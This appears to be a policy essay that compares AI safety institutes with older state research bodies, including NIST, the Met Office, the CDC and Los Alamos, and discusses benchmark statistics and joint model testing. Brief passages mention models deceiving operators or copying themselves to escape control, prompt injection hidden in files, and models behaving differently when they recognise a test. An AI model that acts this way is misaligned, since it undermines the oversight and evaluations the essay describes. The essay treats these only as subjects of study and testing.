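# Lessons from national laboratories and public science agencies for AI safety institutes

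## Government AI institutes and the older state research bodies

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and does or funds research on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

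Governments were running other research bodies long before they set up AI institutes. Britain has had a weather office since 1854, and the United States has had a measurement institute since 1901 and a nuclear weapons laboratory since 1943. People who design or criticise AI institutes take all of these as models, but the models conflict. A weather office publishes its results every few hours, while a weapons laboratory keeps most of its work secret. The right model for an AI institute depends on which parts of AI safety research a state can do well.

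### What an AI institute does

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave its new institute three jobs in the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. DSIT listed four subjects for the early ones:

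- whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon;
- what it does to people and society, for example through manipulation or biased answers;
- whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker;
- whether it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), as it is now called, runs such tests on advanced AI models both before and after the companies that develop them release them. Testing before release, or pre-deployment testing, is more valuable because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but they see a weakness in its dependence on companies' goodwill, since it has no legal power to make them hand over a model.

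DSIT ruled out regulatory powers for the institute from the start. The institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for any decision to release one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how researchers at the US road safety agency crash cars into walls, publish the data and then prescribe national standards. An AI institute tests systems and publishes some of the results, but someone else has to act on them.

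*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, the last of which dates from February 2024, share a basic design: each is a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator that enforces the EU's AI law. The paper also collected complaints that analysts were already making, including that the institutes were too close to the industry they examined and that they duplicated existing bodies, especially those that write standards. A country with a respected standards agency could give it the work, as the United States did.

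### Changing names

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable general models then available. In November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. This dropped a subject on DSIT's 2023 list, though AISI still names human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

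The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the centre was to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing.

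The centre's third name came from President Trump's order in autumn 2026 that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal NASA documents to trace the order's effects on that agency. By 12 October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the American government now uses the term for all AI.

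The order seems to have changed little besides the name. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 sentence, with only "AI" changed to "SI". The tasks listed below it include voluntary testing agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", neither of which has a counterpart in the British founding paper.

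### Where governments have put their institutes

Until July 2026 AISI sat in DSIT, an ordinary ministry created on 7 February 2023 (DSIT, 2026). Andy Burnham broke up the ministry in his first week as prime minister. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI and AI strategy goes to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Cyber policy went to the culture department, and the news site The Record noted that this separated it from AI security work for the first time.

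The move divided opinion at once. A place next to the prime minister suggests priority, but Ball (2026) warned in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that scattering the rest of AI policy across departments might leave nobody in charge of it. Ball also quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done before September or October. The paperwork has been slow, and on 30 November AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT. That notice was at the foot of the page carrying the directors' letter to their new chief, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

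The American institute has formally remained part of NIST under all three of its names, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office as well.

In January 2025 the French government formed INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, as a partnership of four existing bodies, without creating a new organisation. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate are in charge of it. The partners are the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a team of technical experts on digital platforms, and the national metrology laboratory, LNE. Metrology is the science of measurement, including how to make measurements from different places comparable.

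South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory that dates from the 1970s. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. In May 2024, Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, a centre it had funded since 2022.

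An institute inherits much of its host's strengths and limits. NIST gave its institute a century of practice in writing voluntary standards with industry, and a position far down in a large department. AISI has direct access to the prime minister, and a prime minister was able to move it within days of taking office. A university host makes it easy to publish but awkward to hold secret material. France's institute was quick to set up, but each of its four partners has another main job. Korea's has the clearest basis in statute of the five, which may matter more than it appears to, because a government can rename a unit by press release but needs parliament to repeal a law.

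### Four older kinds of body

NIST is a measurement institute, a body that maintains a country's units of measurement and works out how to measure new things reliably. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, when American makers of electrical instruments were still sending them to Europe for calibration. The founding law let the bureau determine physical constants and the properties of materials only when science or industry needed the figures and could not get accurate enough ones elsewhere. In 2023, DSIT placed nearly the same restriction on AISI, which was to take up research that universities and industry could not do or were not doing. NIST is legally a federal agency within a department, staffed by civil servants.

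The Board of Trade, then the ministry for commerce and shipping, set up Britain's weather service, the Met Office, in 1854. Under a naval officer, Robert FitzRoy, it gathered observations from ships so that captains could plan safer and faster passages. FitzRoy began issuing storm warnings and daily public forecasts in 1861, though forecasting was not part of the original job. The Met Office is now a trading fund, a part of government that keeps its own accounts and covers its costs by charging customers. Its largest customer is the state.

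The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the best-known public health agency. The Public Health Service opened it in Atlanta in 1946, as the Communicable Disease Center, to continue a wartime programme against malaria in the southern states. It is now an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services. Much of its work is surveillance, which in public health means continuously collecting and analysing data on disease to guide action.

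A national laboratory is a large, permanent research site with a public mission assigned by the state, which owns the site or provides most of its funding. The US Army founded the one at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943 to design an atomic bomb. The government owned the site and the University of California ran it under contract; a consortium that includes the university runs it now. In a contractor-operated laboratory like this, the scientists work for the contractor, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them.

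### Why a state does research at all

The textbook reason for state research is that knowledge is often a public good. Many ships can use the same storm warning, and it is hard to keep the warning from captains who have not paid. A private forecaster would therefore collect only a fraction of what the warnings are worth, and would produce too few. A reliable method for detecting that an AI model is deceiving its testers would also be a public good, since every developer and every government could use it.

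This argument supports public funding, but it does not by itself show that a public body should do the research in-house, with its own staff, because a government can pay a university or a company to produce a public good.

In 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for governments to test AI models themselves. First, testing whether a model could help with weapons or attacks on the state takes very sensitive knowledge, and the department held that only governments could run such tests. The second reason was independence from commercial interests. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Public staff have no shares in the product, but their superiors have industrial policies, and an institute that depends on voluntary access has a motive to stay on good terms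 with developers.

Economists have added a third reason, which concerns quality. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, with prisons as their main example. They assumed that no contract can list everything the buyer cares about. Whoever manages the service can put effort into ideas that raise quality and into ideas that save money but lower quality in ways the contract does not mention.

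A manager who puts effort *e* into cutting costs saves *c(e)* in money and does hidden damage *b(e)* to quality. From society's point of view, the manager should stop when one more unit of effort yields just one unit of saving net of damage, where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private contractor keeps the saving but does not bear the damage, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. A public manager needs permission to change anything and receives little of the gain, and so makes too little effort both to cut costs and to raise quality.

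Public provision does better in this model when saving money does a lot of hidden damage and new ideas matter less. Hart and colleagues therefore thought the case was strong for public provision of police and armed forces, and for contracting out refuse collection and weapons production.

AI evaluation fits the first half of the model well. A contract can fix which models to test, how many runs to make and when to report. It can hardly fix how hard the testers must try to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. DSIT knew the problem and put it on the institute's research list: evaluators may underestimate what a system can do. A contractor who gives up early saves money and delivers a reassuring report, and the buyer cannot easily tell it from a reassuring result. (A contractor who wants repeat business has some reason to be careful, which softens the point.)

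The other half of the model tells against the state. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, new ideas are most of what the buyer is paying for, and these are what the model predicts public employees will undersupply. So the theory does not hand AI safety research as a whole to government or to anyone else. It has to go line by line, with four questions for each line of research:

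1. *Does it need access or knowledge that only the state has?* Tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons do. A test of how well a model writes ordinary software does not. Access to unreleased models is a doubtful case, since developers can grant it to whomever they like.
2. *Would anyone else supply it?* The answer changes with time. In 2023 DSIT could say that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. A state body that goes on doing what others have learned to do well is spending scarce staff on the wrong thing.
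3. *Does it gain from independence of developers?* It gains most where a developer would profit from one answer rather than another, as with a finding that a finished model is too dangerous to release. For a mathematical proof, which anyone competent can check, the author's employer matters much less.
4. *Can it survive public pay, budgets and politics?* Some work needs the same specialists for ten years, or produces results that embarrass a minister.

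The last question differs from the others because a line of research can fully deserve public support and still fail it. In that case, it makes sense for the state to pay someone outside government to do the work.

### How far the comparison can go

The well-known cases are a biased sample. People remember Los Alamos because the bomb worked, and few write histories of laboratories that governments quietly closed. Official inquiries are biased toward failure, because governments order them after something has gone badly wrong. Both kinds of record contain little about long periods of routine, competent work. Famous cases therefore cannot show how likely an arrangement is to succeed. They are better evidence of how things happen, such as what a minister did with an unwelcome result, and similar steps may recur in an AI institute.

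AI institutes also depend more on private companies than the older bodies did. In 1943 the US government owned the Los Alamos site, the materials and the designs. FitzRoy lent captains their instruments and got their records in return. An AI institute studies products that private companies build, own and understand better than it does, and it has to ask the companies for access. The measurement institute is the closest parallel because it has always served private manufacturers, but they came to it voluntarily when they wanted calibrated instruments.

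Speed is another problem for AI institutes. FitzRoy's office issued its first public forecast seven years after it was founded. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.2, is asking for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. The timetable is fast by the historical standards of measurement institutes, but NIST will accept comments until 22 February 2027, six months after GLM-5.3 came out.

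## The case for a measurement institute

Britain founded the National Physical Laboratory in 1900, and the United States founded the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, a year later. Manufacturers could send either laboratory a thermometer or a set of weights and get it back with a certificate stating how far it was from the national standard. The certificates let a buyer and a seller who had never met mean the same thing by a degree or an ohm, though neither laboratory told anyone what to build or buy.

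Some people want AI institutes to improve how AI is measured. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the American institute, Keller, Steed and Bergman complained that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid. Some publish scores without error bars. They propose "measurement science", or metrology, as the remedy. The institutes' ten-member international network also moved towards measurement at a meeting in San Diego in 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that it stopped calling itself a network of AI safety institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

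*On the US AI Safety Institute*, published early in 2025 in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, made the practical case with an imaginary hospital. Its technology chief wants to buy an AI system to update patient records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job and write a report about it. Neither the regulator nor the hospital can define a good job in measurable terms, so more paperwork will not help them. The article calls for a government institute to publish tools and guidelines that others could use to write tests, rather than write tests for every industry itself.

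Much of what people ask of AI policy depends on measurement. A law that applies only to models above some level of ability requires a way to measure that ability, and so does a developer's promise to hold back a model that could help someone make a weapon. If testers get different results, a developer can quote the one it likes. A measurement institute has no product to favour, and companies have little reason to avoid it because it cannot fine them or block a release. Disputes over a battery additive in the 1950s and an encryption standard in the 2010s hurt NIST's reputation for neutrality, but manufacturers still send it their instruments.

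### How metrologists make results comparable

Metrologists start by defining the quantity they want to measure, and they can do so without a deep theory of it. In 1900 the Swedish engineer Johan August Brinell proposed measuring the hardness of a metal by pressing a steel ball into it with a known force and measuring the dent. The size of the ball, the force and the formula that converts the dent into a number define the quantity, so two engineers who use the same ones can compare their steel.

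NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "measurement construct" for the ability a tester wants to measure, and asks testers to define it in advance, including what they are leaving out. Keller and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A benchmark, or standardised test, measures how accurately a model answers maths problems, but someone reports the result as a finding about "mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the concept in its title.

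The next requirement is a stable reference. From 1889 to 2019, the reference for mass was a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault outside Paris. In AI testing, the reference could be a fixed set of questions, provided that the procedure for asking them and grading the answers was fixed too. It could also be a model whose weights anyone can download, since the file does not change.

Metrologists also attach an uncertainty to every value, meaning a range within which the true value probably lies. This makes it possible to link a user's measurement back to the reference, a property they call traceability. An inspector checks a grocer's scales with a test weight. A regional laboratory has compared the test weight with a better one, and the national institute has compared the better one with its own standard. Each comparison adds some uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the uncertainties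 combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so that steps of 3, 4 and 12 milligrams give

√(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 milligrams.

The worst step accounts for nearly all of the total, so a better national standard would hardly help the grocer. AI testing has nothing as orderly as this chain. As a rough equivalent, a tester could run the reference questions on an open model that an institute had already measured, and start on new models only after reproducing the institute's score.

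Finally, several laboratories measure the same object and compare results, because a laboratory with a faulty set-up can repeat its measurement a hundred times and get nearly the same wrong answer each time. If two laboratories' results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, at least one has missed a source of error.

None of these steps determines how much of a quantity is too much. *Reality Check* (2025) separates measurement, which assigns a number or category to an attribute, from evaluation, which puts the result into context. An institute built on this model would mostly do measurement.

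### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose that a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and that the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between a score like this and the score the model would get on the whole pool. Here it is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 61 to 79.

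A rival model correctly answers 76 of a separate 100 questions from the same pool, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The two uncertainties combine as those of the weights did, so the six-point difference has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.3²), or about 6.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +18, which includes zero, so the test has not established that the rival is better. If the two models were equally good, a gap of six points or more in either direction would still occur about one time in three.

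Adding questions improves precision slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. With these scores, each model would need to answer about 420 questions before a six-point gap became statistically significant.

It is often cheaper to give both models the same questions, so that neither gets an easier test. Suppose the rival gets everything right that the first model did, and six more. If the models were equally good, all six differences would favour the same model only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), so chance is a poor explanation. But the rival could also reach 76 by getting 16 questions right that the first model missed and missing 10 that it got right. Chance easily explains that six-point gap. The published totals would be the same in both cases, which is one reason to ask testers for question-by-question results.

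The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguished "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of questions like them. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy. Its intervals are too wide for someone who cares only about those hundred questions. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in general.

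NIST applied a more elaborate method to results from 22 leading language models. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. NIST also found that in GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. This is a reason to be wary of reading a model's score as a level of human expertise.

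### Face recognition

The closest precedent for measuring AI models is NIST's long series of tests on face recognition algorithms. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) relied on them to argue for a permanent, voluntary AI testing agency inside NIST. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reported that developers had been able to submit algorithms at any time since 2017. The rolling tests began with one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In February 2018 NIST added one-to-many searches, which look for a face in a database. The test photographs range from visa portraits and mugshots to selfies and webcam images.

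A developer submits a software library that fits an interface NIST has specified, and NIST runs it. The company does not have to explain how its algorithm works, but NIST publishes the accuracy results under the company's name. For its main identification test, NIST holds 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. Developers have no access to these photographs, so they cannot train their algorithms on them. NIST also limits participants in the main tests to one submission every four months, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to the hidden photographs by trial and error.

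The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, which Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* defines as follows:

- the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold;
- the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

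Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a company could make either figure look good by letting the other get worse. NIST prevents this by setting every algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate and then ranking the algorithms by their false non-match rates.

Participation grew even though no law required it. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. The software company Neurotechnology, which takes part, now counts 451 developers in the one-to-one results. New entrants were still joining in March 2026, including a Vietnamese telecoms company, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The best algorithms also became much more accurate, failing to find a matching photograph in about 4% of database searches in 2014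 and about 0.2% in 2018. That improvement cannot be credited to NIST's tests, since the whole field was adopting neural networks, but without the tests no one could state it with confidence.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. NIST found that most of the algorithms performed differently on different demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

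The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body with an interest in the matter, replied with another figure from the same study: only four of the 116 algorithms that NIST tested on American mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Both statements can be true. Rates of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another differ a hundredfold, yet both are far below 1%. NIST's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted, adds that some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, and that operators have to know which algorithm their system uses. The argument had moved from whether face recognition "is biased" to particular products and their rates.

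Two features that made this testing work are missing for frontier models. First, every pair of photographs has a correct answer, whereas experts can disagree about whether a model's reply would really help a poisoner. Second, companies gave NIST their software to run, but the developer of a frontier model usually keeps it on its own servers. The tester has to send the questions there, so they are no longer completely secret.

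### Joint tests of AI models

AISI's main contribution to a common procedure is Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works on them and with what tools, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Inspect runs the tasks on whichever model the tester picks and logs every step, so another team can repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. AISI shared Inspect with testers from the European Union and Australia for joint work. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has moved its evaluations onto it. NAAIMES points new evaluators to Inspect and to Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, because both come with many public benchmarks installed.

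A common program does not guarantee a common result. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer in the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

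| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first GSM8K score, 89.9, was more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the discrepancies to how their software extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on output length. Without the comparison, Singapore's score would have seemed accurate.

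The gap of more than nine points on SQuAD2.0 came from different instructions to the model, not from a mistake. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the British team gave it only basic ones. Both gaps are many times larger than the stated uncertainties of about half a point. As with the grocer's scales, the largest source of error, here the testers' procedure, far outweighs the rest.

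AI testers must therefore decide how much effort to put into getting a good score from a model, a decision hardness testers never face. The network's guidance is that marking should be the same for every model, but the instructions may vary if the aim is to find the best a model can do. That is sensible for dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also look for the instructions that work. The score then partly reflects the tester's skill, so two institutes can compare scores only if they also report how much effort went into getting them.

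A later exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part, in which British, European and Australian testers gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They then changed the settings one at a time. Most changes had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the amount of text a model could process led to almost no more solved puzzles. The uncertainty intervals were still wide, and going from five attempts to ten did little to narrow them.

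When the testers read the transcripts, they found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model would probably have worked around the faults, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making them look stronger.

The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, where the difficulty was defining safe behavior. In some tasks, a safe agent had to refuse the user's request. In others, the request was harmless, and the agent had to complete it while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a file. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across both kinds of task was extremely difficult to interpret.

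The network's first joint guidance, finished in July 2026, avoids most of these problems by being narrow. It covers automated tests, mainly of capability, that use existing sets of questions. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Britain had the excluded tests most in mind when it set up its institute. Agents are the next topic, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

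### NIST's programme in 2026

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January, treats a benchmark as a "measurement instrument". Its advice for testers covers the process from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result.

In July NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched a testing service much like the one for face recognition. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party. Organisations with specialised data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST keeps the data hidden, runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. A hospital group could find out how the leading models perform on its records without giving the records to any developer. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but the service started with three tests and results from one model.

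The tests closest to AI safety come from CAISSI. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the institute. Its 600 questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and Scale keeps them private so that models cannot train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50%, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use.

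Scale's lead researcher said the aim was to study how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model. A score on 600 questions does not measure that directly, which Keller and colleagues would recognise as a problem of construct validity. A novice may not know what to ask, may misread a correct answer or may lack the skill to carry it out. But a model might also guide someone step by step through work that no exam question covers.

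Measuring directly how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task requires human volunteers. Researchers give one group the model and another group only what they would have had anyway, such as internet search, and set both a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. NIST published a draft on how to do such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November.

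Studies that test how much a model helps people are usually less precise than tests using exam questions, because volunteers are expensive and samples are therefore small. Suppose that 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 2 percentage points to about 38. A minister could reasonably ignore an uplift of 2 points but would have to act on one of 38. A study large enough to distinguish between them might well take so long that the model would be replaced before it finished.

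### Measuring what nobody has defined

One objection is that metrologists can help only once there is a quantity to measure, and nobody has said what quantity "dangerous capability" or "safe" refers to. Under NIST's AI risk framework, which Brookings quotes, a system is safe if it does not endanger people, property or the natural world. This is a good aim, but the definition gives no unit for measuring safety.

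The tests also become less useful as models improve. Early in 2025, Hyperdimensional cited FrontierMath as an extremely difficult mathematics test, but noted that people already spoke of a crisis in evaluation because the best models beat tests so quickly. In September 2026, about fourteen months after launching FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored so highly that the tier no longer distinguished between them.

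Defenders of the measurement model can reply that physical units also came into use before people understood what they were measuring. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit was making mercury thermometers that agreed with one another in the 1710s, when nobody knew what heat was. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a scale independent of any particular substance until 1848. Telegraph companies needed to locate faults in undersea cables, and in 1865 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science issued standard coils as a unit of resistance, decades before J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897. The unit later proved to be more than 1% smaller than the committee had intended, but the coils still worked for finding faults because they agreed with one another.

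Physical instruments also have limited ranges. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so metrologists measure lower temperatures with other instruments and match the scales where their ranges overlap. AI institutes could do the same by running an old test and its harder replacement on the same set of models before retiring the old one. Statistical methods like NIST's, which estimate ability and difficulty together, suit this well.

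The reply works for abilities with checkable results, such as finding a flaw in a program. It is weaker for danger, partly because a model can adapt to the test. Publishing a test for hardness does not make steel harder, but a developer can train a model on published questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Keeping the questions hidden prevents such training for a while but does little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

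The other weakness is that it is hard to infer harm from a measurement. Doctors could measure a patient's temperature long before they knew what it meant. In 1868 the German physician Carl Wunderlich published an analysis of readings from about 25,000 patients that connected temperature with the course of disease. No comparable record connects a model's score on chemistry questions with attacks, and nobody wants to wait for enough attacks to compile one. Institutes have to test models on harmless substitute tasks and ask experts how closely these resemble the real task, which more precise scores can't establish.

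## The case for a forecasting service on the model of a weather office

Governments usually take months to write guidance and years to pass a law. If an AI institute only measures what current models can do, its government will often begin preparing for a new ability only after people have started using it. An institute could instead publish regular forecasts of where AI is heading and later check them against what happened, as weather offices do.

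Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early case for something close to such a service. They distinguished measurement from monitoring, which means repeating a measurement so that a government notices change. Governments already monitor inflation and road traffic, but for AI they relied on occasional meetings of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow. Deepfakes and commercial face recognition had surprised governments, although researchers had worked on the underlying technology for more than a decade.

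Whittlestone and Clark also argued that progress was partly predictable. They pointed to "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. An official who watched where companies were using large amounts of computing power could tell early who was likely to build a highly capable model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) depends even more on advance notice. It argues that governments should track AI so that they know when to restrain it, and that they must do so before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research.

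An AI forecast would be a public good, like a storm warning. One good estimate of when AI models will be able to break into a typical company network would help every ministry and most businesses. Developers make forecasts too, but their wish to impress investors and reassure regulators could bias those forecasts. A public institute would also build up a record of past forecasts, which few expert advisers to governments offer, and outsiders could use that record to judge how far to trust the institute.

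### FitzRoy's storm warnings

In 1859 a storm drove the steamship *Royal Charter* onto the coast of Anglesey, and nearly everyone on board died. FitzRoy, who ran Britain's weather office, was convinced that a warning could have saved the ship. He won permission for a warning service in June 1860 (Burton 1989, *The History of the British Meteorological Office to 1905*). Within three months, telegraph clerks at 13 coastal stations were taking observations for him. He also exchanged data with Paris every day, sending five British reports and receiving six continental ones.

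FitzRoy issued his first storm warnings on 6 February 1861. When a telegram arrived, the coastal station hoisted a cone or a drum up a mast, because these shapes look the same from every direction. In August he went beyond his instructions and began sending daily forecasts to the newspapers. "Prophecies and predictions they are not," he wrote, preferring the word "forecast" for an opinion based on science. He assumed that weather systems generally moved from west to east, and used that assumption to interpret changes in pressure, wind and temperature at each station.

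Some scientists thought FitzRoy's method unsound, and shipowners disliked losing money while their captains waited in harbour. After FitzRoy died in 1865, the government asked a committee of three under the scientist Francis Galton to examine his work. In April 1866 the committee recommended ending the daily forecasts but keeping the storm warnings while someone worked out and tested the principles behind them. In a passage that a minister read to the Commons, recorded in Hansard's *Storm Warnings Resolution*, it called the warnings "too full of promise of practical utility to be allowed to die". The Met Office's *Robert FitzRoy* gives a different account, in which the committee concluded that all forecasting should end.

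The warnings stopped all the same. The government asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to take charge of the work. The Society refused to issue warnings until the method was more strictly scientific, and said the government could find another way to provide them if it wanted them. The Board of Trade did not find one, and ended the service on 7 December 1866 with eight days' notice.

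Parliament received 28 petitions asking for the warnings to resume, and the Board eventually threatened to cut off the new scientific committee's money. From the end of 1867, the committee sent telegrams about storms that were already blowing somewhere on the coast. A typical message reported a westerly storm at Penzance, and captains elsewhere had to work out whether it was coming their way. Full warnings returned in 1874 and public forecasts in 1879. According to Burton, the office's director acknowledged in 1887 that its forecasting principles were still mainly FitzRoy's, so the interruption had done little to improve the method.

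### When to use an immature science

The dispute was partly about how often FitzRoy had been right. Hansard records 75% for his storm warnings over three years, but only 38% for wind direction. The Galton committee's report also contained less flattering figures, which officials had produced by counting each station separately. When FitzRoy warned the north-east coast of England, they recorded nine warnings, one for each station with an observer. If a gale then reached only one of the nine, they counted one success and eight failures. When Burton counted the December 1863 warnings again by sea area, as the Met Office would now, the success rate rose from 61% to 90%. But any gale in the next 72 hours counted as a success, and in a British December a warning might well have succeeded by chance.

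Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, argued that the Royal Society was wrong to put research before warnings. Engineers used rules about the strength of metals that nobody could fully explain, and sailors similarly corrected their compasses in iron ships. He said that a science that aims at prediction improves fastest by continually comparing its predictions with events. Stopping the warnings would therefore slow the research that was supposed to justify them.

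Thomas Milner Gibson, the minister who had set up the Galton inquiry, raised a better objection, that FitzRoy might have a personal knack for forecasting that no successor could learn. Relying on one person's skill would be a serious fault in a public service, but the evidence is against it. By late 1864 FitzRoy's deputy, Thomas Babington, was doing most of the forecasting, and he continued after FitzRoy's death.

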